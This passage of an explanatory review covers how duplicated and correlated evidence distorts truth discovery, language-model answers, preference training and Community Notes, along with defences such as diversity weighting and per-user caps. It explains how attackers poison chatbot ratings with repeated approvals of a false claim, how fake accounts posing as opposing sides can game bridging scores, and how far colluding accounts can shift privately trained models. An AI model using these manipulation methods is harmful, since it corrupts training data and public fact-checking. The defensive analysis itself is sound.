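| Same true value | 64% | 76.8% | multiplied by 1.2 |
| Same false value | 0.4% | 16.1% | multiplied by 40 |
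| Different values | 35.6% | 7.1% | divided by 5 |

With these numbers, sources 3 and 4 share two truths and three errors, which multiplies the odds of copying by more than 90,000. Sources 1 and 2 share three truths and disagree twice, which divides the odds by about 14.

Dong and colleagues reduce the weight of a copier's entries rather than discarding them, since a copier may have found or checked some of them independently. If sources 4 and 5 each copy 80% of their entries from source 3, each counts as 0.2 of a vote. Sources 3, 4 and 5 then have 1.4 votes together, fewer than the two votes of sources 1 and 2, which corrects the entries for Dewitt and Halevy. The entry for Carey is still wrong, because sources 1 and 2 disagree and BEA leads with 1.4 votes to one each. The method corrects that entry by also giving more weight to sources that have proved accurate.

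The calculation seems to require knowing in advance which entries are false, so Dong and colleagues estimate the truth, use that estimate to work out who copied, reduce the copiers' votes, and repeat until the results settle. In their experiments with real and synthetic data, this was much more accurate than methods that ignore copying. They work out who copied whom by comparing accuracy. As *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (2009) explains, a source is probably a partial copier if the entries it shares with another source are much more or less accurate than its other entries.

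Because the method compares errors rather than wording, it could in principle also expose outlets that repeatedly collude on false claims. It would need a long record to do so, and a single coordinated lie provides almost none. A shared error is the strongest evidence of copying when the mistake is unusual. If many people believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia, two independent sources can easily both make that mistake. Shared errors are also much weaker evidence in thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which allow only one wrong answer. In the illustration above, a shared error would then multiply the odds of copying by 4.2 instead of 40.

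Sometimes a platform can observe the connections between sources instead of inferring them. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) describes work that used Twitter's records of who followed and retweeted whom to improve estimates of which claims were true.

### Splitting one source and merging several

A grouping method can mistakenly put reports from one source into separate groups (a *false split*), which gives that source too much weight. It can also put reports from separate sources into one group (a *false merge*), which hides real corroboration. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and Wang, 2026) measured how much each error changes a model's answer.

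In one experiment, four small open-weight models answered yes-or-no questions with evidence on both sides. The evidence for one side consisted of four 40-word passages, shown either as four records or as one record with the same words in the same order. When all four passages came from one document, splitting them into four records raised the probability of the answer they supported by 10 to 33 percentage points, depending on the model and question set. When the passages came from four separate sources, merging them into one record lowered that probability by 9 to 32 points.

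The two effects are about equally large, which suggests that the models responded mainly to the number of records and hardly to whether the sources were separate. Part of the change came from the extra headings and labels that four records need. When both versions had the same number of slots, labels and characters, the effects shrank to between 0.6 and 13 points. All 16 comparisons still showed an effect in the expected direction, although four were too small to distinguish from chance.

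Results were less consistent in a test with invented products. Each product had either four differently written texts based on one marketing brief or four texts based on separate tests. Presenting the marketing texts as separate records instead of one increased their influence on three models by 10 to 27 points but reduced it on Mistral-7B by 4 points. With Qwen3-8B, splitting the four independent texts in the same way raised their influence by 41 points in one order and lowered it by 50 in the reverse order. A developer can control what goes into the prompt by grouping texts correctly, but still has to measure how a particular model reacts.

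Text comparison also failed in the same test, where MinHash did not group any of the reworded marketing texts. An embedding model grouped all the texts correctly, probably because the independent texts described different things, such as laboratory results and repair records, and were easy to tell apart. Embeddings separated copies from independent reports less cleanly in the news study, where the independent reports described the same event.

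Liu and colleagues point out that the right grouping can also depend on the claim. Suppose two newspapers cover a factory fire. Both take the number of injured from the same agency report, but each interviews its own witness about the cause. The articles count as one source for the number of injured and two for the cause. A system that assigns each article to a single group will get one of these wrong.

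False splits help anyone who spreads copies, while false merges mostly hurt true claims with several real sources. When Metales and colleagues raised the rate of false merges in their simulation from 5% to 30%, phi4 accepted 42% of true claims, down from 49%, and accepted the same number of copied and reworded lies.

### When counting once loses evidence

Even with perfect grouping, a developer must still decide how much each group should count. The simplest rule is to count every source once, which the developer can state in the prompt. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) tested whether this instruction brings models closer to the correct answer.

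Each problem had a yes-or-no question and two sources, with three reports from each. Every report was right 65% of the time. The researchers varied the correlation between reports from the same source, from 0, where their errors were unrelated, to 1, where the reports were always identical. This allowed them to calculate the correct probability for each problem. If yes and no are equally likely beforehand and all six reports point to yes, the correct probabilities are:

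| Correlation between one source's reports | Worth of three agreeing reports from one source | Correct probability of yes | Probability if each source counts once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 reports | 97.6% | 77.5% |
| 0.3 | 1.70 reports | 89.2% | 77.5% |
| 0.6 | 1.27 reports | 82.9% | 77.5% |
| 1 | 1 report | 77.5% | 77.5% |

Counting once is right only in the last row. With a correlation of 0.3, a second agreeing report from the same source still adds about half as much evidence as an independent one, and a third adds about a sixth. (Kish's formula gives slightly different values, 1.88 reports instead of 1.70, because it applies to averages of numerical estimates and not to yes-or-no reports.)

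The prompts told the models how reliable and how correlated the reports were. Each model answered 2,976 problems, once without the instruction and once with an instruction to use only the earliest report from each source. Shao and colleagues measured the average squared distance between a model's probability and the correct one. The table shows how much the instruction reduced that distance, so a negative number means that it made the answers worse:

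| Model | Unrelated errors (correlation 0) | Identical reports (correlation 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −0.044 | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.044 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −0.030 | +0.030 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +0.014 | +0.003 |

Opus and Sol were almost perfect without the instruction. With it, they followed the rule exactly, and at a correlation of 0 their answers were typically about 21 percentage points away from the correct probability. Haiku gave too much weight to agreeing reports at every correlation, so the instruction helped it when the reports were strongly correlated and hurt it when they were not. The effect switched from harmful to helpful somewhere between correlations of 0.3 and 0.6.

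Luna improved at a correlation of 0 even though it mostly failed to follow the rule. Without the instruction, it tended to repeat the starting probability given in the prompt, and the instruction made it use the reports somewhat more. Its gain at a correlation of 1 is too small to distinguish from chance.

Metales and colleagues found the opposite problem in older judges, several of which ignored a note that the reports shared one source. Opus and Sol perfectly followed the instruction to count each source once, but that instruction was wrong for most of the problems. A developer who checked only whether models followed it would have rated these two highest, even though it harmed their results the most.

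Shao and colleagues also tried a gentler note, telling the models that copies add nothing but that different original reports from one source may add something. This did almost no harm to any of the four models, but it gave Haiku a gain of only 0.003 on identical reports, a tenth of the gain from the strict instruction. Which instruction is better depends on the model and on how correlated the reports usually are.

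Real systems seldom have a figure for that correlation. In a follow-up with 998 of the problems, the researchers replaced the exact figures with verbal descriptions of how dependent the reports were. Opus matched the correct probability in 319 cases and Sol in 435, whereas both had matched it in all 998 when given the figures. Shao and colleagues therefore recommend that developers try the instruction on questions with known answers and compare the errors with and without it. Such a test can be inexpensive, since all their runs with the four commercial models cost about $99.

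### Deleting, merging and discounting

The experiments suggest treating different kinds of repetition differently. It is safe to delete a copy that adds nothing, such as the same wire story on a second website. Even then, developers should keep a record of what they deleted, because they can't undo a false merge once the text is gone.

Merging suits reports that share a source but differ in content. Suppose one newspaper prints an agency's story about a drug trial, and another later prints the same story with a paragraph on side effects. A system that keeps only the earliest version loses that paragraph. Merging the two versions into one record would preserve it and still count them as a single source. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, a record that combined four passages from one document raised the probability of the answer they supported by 3 to 30 points over a record with only one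 of the passages. Discarded content can therefore affect the answer a great deal, though the study did not measure accuracy.

Another weakness of keeping the earliest report is that whoever publishes first speaks for the whole group. Shao and colleagues calculated that taking the majority view among each source's reports would be more accurate. When the reports' errors are unrelated, the average squared distance from the correct probability is 0.019 for the majority rule and 0.045 for keeping the earliest report. The advantage shrinks as the errors become more correlated and disappears when the reports are identical.

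Discounting suits reports that are only partly independent, such as two economists' forecasts based on the same statistics. Each additional report still counts, but for less than one from an independent source. This requires estimating how dependent the reports are, and their similarity can be a rough guide.

### What counts as a duplicate rating

A thumbs-up contains no text of its own, so a developer has to decide which features make two ratings duplicates. The obvious candidates are the account that sent them, the prompt, and the claim in the rated answer. They lead to very different counts. Suppose one user approves the same false claim in answers to 200 differently worded prompts, as the attacker did in the experiments by Hillel and colleagues. Another 300 people each approve the same correct answer to one popular question, and one enthusiast rates 40 answers on unrelated subjects:

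| Ratings that count as one | Persistent user (200 ratings) | Popular question (300 ratings) | Enthusiast (40 ratings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 300 | 40 |
| Same prompt | 200 | 1 | 40 |
| Same claim | 1 | 1 | 40 |
| Same account | 1 | 300 | 1 |
| Same account and same claim | 1 | 300 | 40 |

Merging by prompt does the most damage here, because it keeps all of the persistent user's entries and removes those of 299 people who asked a common question. It may still make sense on a leaderboard such as Arena, where an attacker can use a repeated prompt to help recognise a model, but honest users also repeat prompts.

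Merging by claim alone counts the 300 people as one source, although each of them endorsed the claim separately. This might be right for a factual question if they all relied on the same web page, but the ratings don't show whether they did.

The combined rule gives the most sensible count in all three cases. If the user later changes a thumbs-up to a thumbs-down, the system can keep the newer rating. But software has to decide when two answers make the same claim. If it groups answers too broadly, it merges approval of "this drug is safe for adults" with approval of "this drug is safe for children". If it groups them too narrowly, it counts a reworded falsehood as a new claim each time. The rule would also count all 200 approvals of the false claim if each came from a different fake account.

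## Weighting by diversity

*Diversity weighting* keeps all the inputs and changes how much each one counts, whereas removing duplicates forces a yes-or-no decision about every pair. The term covers two methods that solve different problems. Similarity discounting gives less weight to posts or answers that resemble others, and bridging gives more weight to approval from people who usually disagree with each other. Strangers can write nearly identical posts and one person can write very different ones, so a system that is good at one method may still be bad at the other.

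### Making similar posts share their weight

A detector with a similarity threshold of 0.6 treats two posts at 0.61 as one source and two posts at 0.59 as separate sources, so an attacker only has to edit a little more. Berriaud and colleagues avoid the cut-off by making influence fall gradually as posts become more alike. They imagine a feed that picks posts at random, where a post's weight is its chance of appearing. They also assume that someone has chosen a measure of the distance between posts, with identical posts at distance zero. The weights then have to meet five conditions:

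- *Positivity*: every post gets some weight, so nobody can remove a post completely by copying it.
- *Symmetry*: posts in equivalent positions get equal weight.
- *Clone fairness*: posts that are close together get similar weights.
- *Continuity*: small edits to posts change the weights only slightly.
- *Locality*: adding near-copies of one post hardly affects posts beyond a set distance from it.

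Counting every post equally breaks the locality condition, because each added copy reduces the weight of everything else in the feed. Merging posts at a fixed threshold breaks continuity.

Berriaud and colleagues build weights that meet all five conditions in four steps:

1. Choose a radius and link every pair of posts that are no further apart than that.
2. Put two linked posts in the same class if they are linked to exactly the same other posts.
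3. Give every class the same total weight and divide it equally among the posts in the class. They call this *class-uniform* weighting.
4. Repeat this for every radius from zero up to a chosen maximum, and average the results.

Suppose a feed holds ten unrelated posts, and someone adds 90 exact copies of one of them. If every post counts equally, that message gets 91% of the weight, and each of the other nine drops from 10% to 1%. Exact copies belong to the same class at every radius, so class-uniform weighting still gives each of the ten classes 10%. The 91 identical posts share their class's 10%, which is about 0.11% each.

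Averaging over radii deals with copies that aren't exact. Let the maximum radius be 1, and suppose that the 90 additions are reworded versions, each at a distance of 0.05 from the original and from one another. For radii below 0.05, which make up 5% of the range, nothing is linked and the message has 91% of the weight. At every larger radius, its 91 posts form a single class with 10%. The average is

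0.05 × 91% + 0.95 × 10% ≈ 14%

A million such versions would still get less than 14.5% of the feed. But if the versions were 0.5 apart, the same calculation would give them just over half. Attackers therefore gain little from producing more versions but a lot from making them less alike.

Berriaud and colleagues prove that a campaign's share has a ceiling that doesn't depend on the number of versions. The ceiling is very loose. It adds the weight that posts near the target already had to a second term, which, if all radii count equally, is

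2 × (number of original posts)² × (spread of the versions / maximum radius)

In the paper's demonstration, someone adds 20 versions of one message to a feed of 26 posts, with a spread of 0.05 times the maximum radius. The second term of the guarantee is about 68, or 6,800%, so the guarantee rules out nothing. The simulated result is much better. With equal counting, the 20 versions take up nearly half of the feed, and with the new weights they take up about as much as a few independent posts.

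This approach spares the platform from having to accuse anyone of running fake accounts. But making similar posts share their weight can hurt the author of the original. If the 90 additions copy a rival's post but insert the word "not", and that word barely changes the measured distance, the rival's post falls from 10% to about 0.11%, while the copies contradicting it get a combined 9.9%. The positivity condition guarantees only that the rival's weight stays above zero.

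### Near-copies among a chatbot's answers

Similar answers can distort preference training even when every rater is honest and nobody rates twice. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, show this with three answers and three groups of raters. One group, 40% of the raters, ranks the answers A, B, C. Another 30% rank them C, A, B, and the remaining 30% rank them B, C, A. Raters choose between two answers according to the Bradley-Terry formula, so they sometimes choose the one they rank lower.

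When every pair of answers has the same number of comparisons, the standard reward model ranks answers by their average win rate, which is essentially the Borda count. In the table, each answer also draws 50–50 with itself:

| Answer | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Average | Average after adding a copy of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 64% | 45% | 53% | 51% |
| B | 36% | 50% | 64% | 50% | 53% |
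| C | 55% | 36% | 50% | 47% | 48% |

The copy of C changes the winner from A to B, although no rater has changed their mind. B beats C easily and A narrowly loses to C, so the copy gives B another easy win and A another narrow loss. If C and its copy each counted half, the averages would return to 53% for A and 50% for B.

Procaccia and colleagues' *weighted estimate* applies this correction to answers that are similar but not identical. Each answer is a point, such as its embedding, in a space of possible answers. Its weight is the share of that space that lies closer to it than to any other answer in the data. Training then multiplies each comparison's contribution by the weights of both answers. An answer with many near-copies has a small share, so comparisons involving it count for less.

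They illustrate the weights with a square that has answers at three of its corners. The answer at the middle one of these corners has a weight of 0.25, and the other two have 0.375 each. Adding a near-copy of one of the outer answers, a tenth of a side away, changes the weights as follows:

| Answer | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|
| Outer answer that gets a copy | 0.375 | 0.025 |
| Its near-copy | – | 0.395 |
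| Middle answer | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Other outer answer | 0.375 | 0.34 |

The pair's combined weight rises only from 0.375 to 0.42, but the near-copy gets almost all of it because it faces the open part of the square. A feed that used these weights as chances of appearing would be very unfair to the original's author, and Berriaud and colleagues' clone-fairness condition rules out such a jump. The uneven split does less harm in a reward model, since raters who like one of two near-copies will probably like the other.

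In a small experiment, Procaccia and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to write descriptions of Paris and to play three types of rater, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. The standard reward model favoured descriptions about romance, but it favoured descriptions about art after the researchers added near-copies to the data. The weighted version gave roughly the same scores with and without the near-copies.

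They chose this case to illustrate the problem, and they say it does not show how common the problem is. The proof also assumes that every pair of answers is compared many times, but in practice raters often see newly written answers that appear in only one comparison. Grouping similar answers first might help. An unusual answer can also get a large weight just because no other answer is similar to it, even if it is bad.

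These weights apply to answers, not to people, so a persistent user who supplies most of the comparisons between two distinctive answers still decides which one wins.

### Rewarding agreement across a divide

The best-known example of bridging is Community Notes, in which users of X write short corrections to misleading posts and other users rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. Until March 2022, majority rule decided which notes counted as helpful, according to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026). X then switched to a *bridging score*, which is high only when raters who usually disagree with each other approve of the same note. Meta uses the same algorithm.

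The algorithm turns the three possible ratings into 1, 0.5 and 0, and models each one as a sum:

rating = global mean + rater tendency + note quality + (rater viewpoint × note viewpoint)

The global mean is the average of all ratings, and the rater's tendency is how much more generous or harsh that person is than average. Viewpoints are positive or negative numbers that the algorithm infers from the ratings alone. People who rate the same notes alike get similar viewpoints. When a rater's viewpoint and a note's viewpoint have the same sign, their product is positive and accounts for some of the rater's approval. Note quality is the approval that remains. The basic rule publishes a note if its quality is above 0.4 and its viewpoint is between −0.5 and 0.5 (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*).

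Four raters are enough to show how this works. Let the global mean and every rater's tendency be 0.17, which are typical values on X. A "helpful" rating of 1 then leaves 0.66 for the note's quality and viewpoint to explain, and a "not helpful" rating leaves −0.34. The algorithm also penalises large values, and the penalty on quality is five times as heavy as the penalty on viewpoint. With penalty weights of 0.15 and 0.03 per rating, the best-fitting values are:

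| Raters' viewpoints | Ratings | Note quality | Note viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1, −1, +1, +1 | All helpful | 0.57 | 0 |
| +1, +1, +1, +1 | All helpful | 0.11 | 0.54 |
| −1, −1, +1, +1 | Helpful only from the two at +1 | 0.14 | 0.49 |

Four approvals therefore lead to publication only when they come from both sides. If all the raters are at +1, quality and viewpoint explain their approval equally well, and the penalties are lowest when five sixths of it is attributed to viewpoint. A thousand more approvals from the same position would leave the quality at about 0.11. The main advantage over a count is that a large group of like-minded raters can't publish a note merely by growing.

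The protection is weaker if the supporters differ in how partisan they are. For a single note, the algorithm in effect draws a line through the ratings, with the raters' viewpoints along the horizontal axis. The slope is the note's viewpoint, and the height of the line at zero is its quality. Suppose four supporters have viewpoints of 0.25, 0.25, 0.75 and 0.75. The more partisan supporters rate the note no higher than the others do, so the line slopes gently and is still fairly high at zero. The note's quality is 0.42, which is enough for publication even though nobody on the other side has approved it. X prevents this with a separate rule that a published note needs at least four "helpful" ratings from each side.

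### Manufactured disagreement

In *Gaming Consensus*, Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) measured how vulnerable the core formula is to attackers whose accounts pose as opposing sides. Four of the seven authors work on Community Notes at X, so they know the system well but also have a stake in its reputation. They ran all their tests on copies of the published data.

The weakness is that a person's viewpoint is only a summary of their past ratings. An attacker can have accounts rate other notes so that some land on each side, then have all of them approve the target note. In a simulation, 100 such accounts that each rated 100 notes ended up with viewpoints spread from about −0.4 to 0.4.

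Selvam and colleagues then calculated how many added ratings it would take to push real notes over the threshold. They used notes that were less than two weeks old, since X fixes a note's status after that. The table gives the percentage of notes that fewer than ten ratings could push over, depending on how extreme the attacker's accounts could be:

| Notes with a quality score | Viewpoints from −0.4 to 0.4 | Viewpoints from −1 to 1 |
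|---|---|---|
| Below −0.05, the level for "not helpful" | 0% | 0% |
| Below 0.13, the lowest quarter | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Below 0.24, the median | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| Below 0.4, all unpublished notes | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The paper's headline figure of 10.7% assumes accounts at positions that real users occupy but the simulated accounts did not reach, so 7.0% is better supported. Notes that raters clearly rejected were safe from attacks of this size. The notes most at risk had almost passed already, and some of them may have deserved to pass.

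The calculation assumes that only the attacker adds ratings. On the real site, a newly published note attracts attention, and the ratings that follow may remove it. But Selvam and colleagues did not search every combination of ratings, so an attacker might need even fewer than they estimate. Similar attacks can also take down notes that X has published.

They also found that a "not helpful" rating can raise a note's score. Suppose nine raters with a viewpoint of −0.5 all rate a note helpful. Using the penalties from the four-rater example, the algorithm attributes most of their support to viewpoint and gives the note a quality of 0.28. Then a rater at −1, who is on the same side but more extreme, rates it "not helpful". Viewpoint no longer seems to explain the approval, so the best-fitting line becomes almost flat and the quality rises to 0.51, well above the threshold.

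This makes some sense, because criticism from a note's natural allies is evidence that the note isn't mere propaganda. But the critic wanted to lower the score, and nobody on the opposing side has said anything. Selvam and colleagues call the effect undesirable. It occurs only when the existing raters have very similar viewpoints and the new rater is more extreme on the same side.

### How X protects the score

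X's most promising defence is to check each note's score against ratings that X has solicited. Besides the ratings that people give on their own initiative, X solicits some through notifications and a feed of notes that need help. It recalculates each note's quality from the solicited ratings alone, and doesn't publish the note if the result is too different from the score from all ratings. Anyone can still rate any note, so the defence doesn't reduce the number of ratings, but attackers can't decide which of their accounts X will ask. If X asked 1% of contributors about each note, an attacker who wanted ten solicited ratings would need about 1,000 accounts instead of ten.

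Another defence is to look for accounts that rate together unusually often. X may discard their ratings, or recalculate the scores without those ratings to see which notes change a lot. This works better when an attacker reuses the same accounts on many notes, because their shared history grows. A group that acts only once leaves much less evidence. Like any test for synchronised activity, this method can also catch sincere campaigners.

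X also recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters, and any note whose new score is too low has to collect more ratings. The rule requiring four approvals from each side does little against this attack, since the attacker already has accounts on both sides.

The percentages in the table describe the core formula without these defences, so they are not estimates of how often manipulation would succeed on X today. Selvam and colleagues developed the check on solicited ratings in response to their findings, and X has deployed it. They do not report any test of how much manipulation gets past the complete system.

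A related weakness is that the formula gives every rater equal influence on a note's estimated quality once it has accounted for viewpoint. It also places new raters near zero until they have a record, so it treats an unknown account as a neutral judge. To reduce this weakness, Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, propose adding one number per rater that gives more influence to people whose ratings follow the estimated quality of notes more closely. On 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 US presidential election, their method needed 26–40% fewer ratings to reach the same accuracy on heavily rated notes, and simulated attacks moved its scores much less.

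These notes have no answer key, so "accuracy" here means closeness to a note's score once all its ratings are in. A rater who is right when most others are wrong would lose influence under this method.

### Choosing the divide

Both kinds of diversity weighting require someone to decide which differences matter. For similar posts, someone must choose how to measure the distance between them. Berriaud and colleagues leave this choice open and say that it should be transparent and agreed, since publishers' income can depend on it. For bridging, someone must choose the number of axes on which raters can differ. Community Notes uses one axis, so it describes each viewpoint with a single number.

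In many countries, that number matches the main political divide reasonably well. *Algorithmic resolution of crowd-sourced moderation on X in polarized settings across countries* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) compared it with the politicians users follow in 13 countries. In the United States, 95.0% of notes on posts by Republican members of Congress fell on one side of zero, and 94.6% of notes on posts by Democrats fell on the other. In Japan and Brazil, the axis also reflected attitudes towards elites and institutions.

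One number may still be too few. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) refitted the basic formula to 212.9 million ratings with two axes instead of one. The larger axis separated left from right. They interpret the other as trust in institutions such as health agencies and established news outlets. Adding this second axis improved predictions of ratings left out of the fit, while a third helped little.

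If two people share a party but differ in how far they trust health agencies, their agreement on a vaccine note bridges a real divide that a single left–right score can't represent. Andreou and Sirivianos looked at notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely split raters politically. X had published 71.5% of the notes that were also neutral on the second axis, but only 11.7% of those furthest from neutral on it.

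This gap doesn't prove that X wrongly rejected the second group of notes. They got low quality scores with either one axis or two, so some may be less helpful. A rule that required agreement on both axes would presumably reject many of them as well. The current formula records such a note only as weakly political and liked by few people. With a second axis, X could see that the note had strong support from one group of people and opposition from another, but it would still have to decide what to do with the note.

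Adding axes also has drawbacks. Goyal and colleagues point out that a typical rater scores fewer than 1% of all notes, so extra numbers for each person may capture chance patterns. Selvam and colleagues warn that additional axes could represent writing style or humour. A note would then get credit for appealing to both people who like jokes and people who don't, which is weak evidence of whether it is correct.

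### True notes that never bridge

A bridging score measures agreement and doesn't directly measure accuracy. In the four-rater example, if two people at +1 support a note and two at −1 reject it, its quality is 0.14 whether it is true or false. If one side refuses to accept a well-established fact, a correct note about it stays unpublished.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the notes most likely to fail concern the subjects that divide people most. Overall, 12.0% of the notes that called a post misleading reached publication. The figures for notes in the United States vary greatly by subject:

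| Subject | Notes that reached publication |
|---|---|
| Scams, fraud and impersonation | 39.0% |
| War between Russia and Ukraine | 11.7% |
| Presidential candidates and parties | 6.0% |
| Israel and Palestine | 5.5% |

Political notes may also be worse on average, since people have more reason to write misleading ones, so the gap does not measure how many true notes X suppressed. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti see professional fact-checking as a complement for contested subjects. They also point out that the platform's choice of threshold and penalties determines how much remains unresolved.

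Truong and colleagues estimated the losses using simulated notes whose real helpfulness they knew. When 2,000 honest raters each judged all of 2,000 notes, the algorithm left only 1.3% of helpful notes unpublished. When ratings were as sparse and uneven as those on X, it left more than 40% unpublished in every scenario, again with only honest raters. Much of the problem therefore seems to come from too few ratings. Andreou and Sirivianos found something similar for small language communities. X published 7.76% of Greek notes, compared with 10.85% of all notes, but the Greek figure was 11.68% after they adjusted for the number of ratings.

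Requiring agreement also makes it easier for opponents to block a note. In another of Truong and colleagues' simulations, some raters marked down every helpful note. Once they made up about 12% of all raters, no helpful notes got through. X's filter against inaccurate raters, which compares each person with the consensus, removed most of these raters while they were rare. At about 12%, they had shifted the consensus enough for the filter to miss them. The simulation leaves out X's newer defences, and real saboteurs would rarely be so consistent.

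*Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) examines why published notes disappear. Rerunning the algorithm without ratings from people with dissimilar viewpoints made notes appear more helpful. The paper offers two possible explanations, and the ratings alone are consistent with both. Critics from the other side may be catching poor notes, or they may be voting against opponents.

### Different is not the same as independent

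Diversity is useful as evidence only so far as it indicates independent errors, but errors can be shared among diverse posts or independent among similar ones. Suppose fifty residents each look out of their own window and post "the power is out on Mill Road". Because they all use the obvious words, class-uniform weighting gives their fifty posts together as much weight as one stranger's opinion of a film.

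Berriaud and colleagues accept this limitation. In their demonstration, six similar posts from independent users lost weight along with the attacker's twenty. They argue that this is unavoidable if the distance measure can't distinguish real agreement from a campaign. How much it matters depends on what the weights are for. Readers of a feed don't need to see fifty posts about the same power cut, so splitting the weight among those posts works well there. A system that has to decide whether the power is really out should not use the same weights, because they discard most of the evidence.

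People who differ can also make the same mistake, as Kohli's AI judges did. If a left-wing and a right-wing rater both check a note against the same outdated web page, they may both approve it, and the bridging score counts their agreement in full. The score corrects for errors that come from political loyalty, but not for those that come from shared sources, shared instructions or widespread misconceptions.

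Weighting by diversity is also harder to apply to chatbot ratings in practice. A Community Note on X can collect hundreds of ratings, and many raters judge enough notes for their viewpoints to be inferred. A chatbot usually writes a new answer for each person, so often only one user rates it, and the developer can't measure agreement between people with different viewpoints. The developer would first have to group answers by claim and record who rated what.

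Before relying on such a score for factual questions, a developer could test it on questions with known answers. If answers with ten approvals from opposing groups are correct no more often than answers with ten from a single group, the groups' differences are unrelated to their mistakes, and agreement between them deserves no extra weight.

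## Limiting the influence of each user

Suppose 1,000 people each rate an answer once and one more person rates it 300 times. That person supplies 300 of the 1,300 ratings, or 23%. If the system counts only one rating per account, that person's share falls to 1 in 1,001, about 0.1%. If the same person then opens 300 accounts and rates once from each, their share returns to 23%.

An *influence cap* limits how much one user or account can change the result, so anyone who wants more influence through repetition needs more accounts. How well it works depends mostly on how much it costs to get hundreds of accounts. Taking the median across raters limits the effect of one person's exaggerated ratings, but someone with enough accounts can still shift it. The advantage of a cap over removing duplicates or weighting by diversity is that the developer only needs to know which account sent each rating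 and doesn't have to judge how alike two ratings are.

### Capping, normalising and clipping

The simplest cap is a maximum number of ratings per account, either in total or per subject. A total limit of 50 stops an enthusiast who wants to rate 60 unrelated answers, but lets someone else use all 50 ratings on one falsehood. A limit per subject handles both cases better, provided the system can group answers by claim.

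Normalising keeps every rating but gives each account the same total weight, so if one account submits 300 ratings, each counts as 1/300. This stops prolific accounts from dominating but favours accounts that rate only one thing. Suppose 300 honest users each rate 40 answers, including one false answer that they all give a thumbs-down. Each thumbs-down counts as 1/40, for a total of 7.5. Ten fake accounts that approve the false answer and rate nothing else have a total weight of 10, so they outweigh the honest users. Normalising within each subject instead of across all subjects removes the advantage of rating only one thing.

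Clipping happens during training. Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, describe a version that repeats these steps:

1. Pick a random group of users and a few records from each.
2. For each user, work out how the model would have to change to fit those records better, and average over the records.
3. If a user's average change is larger than a set limit, shrink it to the limit.
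4. Average the changes across users, add random noise and update the model.

Because of the averaging in step 2, 300 copies of one rating produce the same change as a single copy. If the limit is 1 and each step uses 100 users, no user can move the average by more than 0.01 in one step. If each record were clipped separately, as is usual in private training, a person with 300 records could still have up to 300 times the influence of a person with one.

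Clipping limits the size of each push but not its direction, so a user's effect can still build up over many steps if they always push the same way. Experiments by Hillel and colleagues suggest that ordinary ratings may not cancel this effect.

Chua and colleagues also measured how much a cap reduces accuracy, using emails from the energy company Enron and treating each sender as one user. The median sender contributed 2 records and the most prolific contributed 5,049, about 380 times the average. The researchers trained GPT-2, a small and old language model, to predict the text, and kept at most 2, 5 or 10 records per sender. Without added noise, the model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 23.0 with a cap of 2, 19.9 with a cap of 5 and 19.5 with a cap of 10. A cap of 2 therefore discarded useful text, but raising the cap from 5 to 10 made little difference. Ratings may behave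 differently, but the same pattern is likely wherever one person's records resemble each other.

### A guarantee for one user and for a group

The noise in step 4 allows a mathematical guarantee called *user-level differential privacy*. Its original purpose is to stop outsiders from learning what any one person contributed, by making the trained model almost the same with or without that person's data. A model that hardly depends on any one person is also hard for one person to manipulate. For any outcome, such as the trained model giving a certain false answer, the guarantee is

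P(outcome with the user's data) ≤ e^ε × P(outcome without it) + δ

A smaller ε means a stricter limit and usually more noise. δ is a tiny allowance, often around 1 in 100,000.

The guarantee weakens quickly when several users work together, because for k users the factor becomes e^(kε), and δ grows as well. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, proved a limit of this form on what an attacker can gain by altering k training records. Xie, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*, extended it to k hostile users. Suppose a model would give a false answer 1% of the time without the attacker. Ignoring δ, the guarantee allows this to rise to at most:

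| ε | 1 hostile account | 3 hostile accounts | 10 hostile accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 1.3% | 2.7% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 20% | almost 100% |
| 3 | 20% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 8 | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

These are worst-case upper limits that hold for any strategy, and a real attack may have much less effect. Ma and colleagues' attacks on simple private models fell short of the theoretical limit, though a cleverer attack might have come closer.

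A developer can't simply choose a very small ε, because the noise also makes the model less accurate. Xie and colleagues studied this trade-off in *federated learning*, where users' devices train copies of a model and send in only the changes. For a system that sorts inputs into categories, they proved that a prediction stays the same if, again ignoring δ,

number of hostile users < ln(confidence in the top category / confidence in the runner-up) / 2ε

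If the confidences are 90% and 10%, the prediction is safe from up to ten hostile users at ε = 0.1, two at ε = 0.5 and one at ε = 1. But a smaller ε requires more noise, which narrows the gap between the two confidences and reduces the number of hostile users the prediction can withstand. In the experiments, moderately strong privacy protected predictions best.

### Tests in preference training

Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test of a per-user limit in preference training, in *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*. They trained a reward model with user-level privacy on comparisons of summaries from 1,800 users, 50 from each, and used it to train the small model Gemma-2-2B. GPT-4 then judged whether the new summaries were better than those from before preference training. At ε = 8, the new summaries won 63% of the time. At the stricter setting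 of ε = 3, they won only 39% of the time, so the noise added for privacy had made the summaries worse than with no preference training. Their method still did better than the other private methods they tried.

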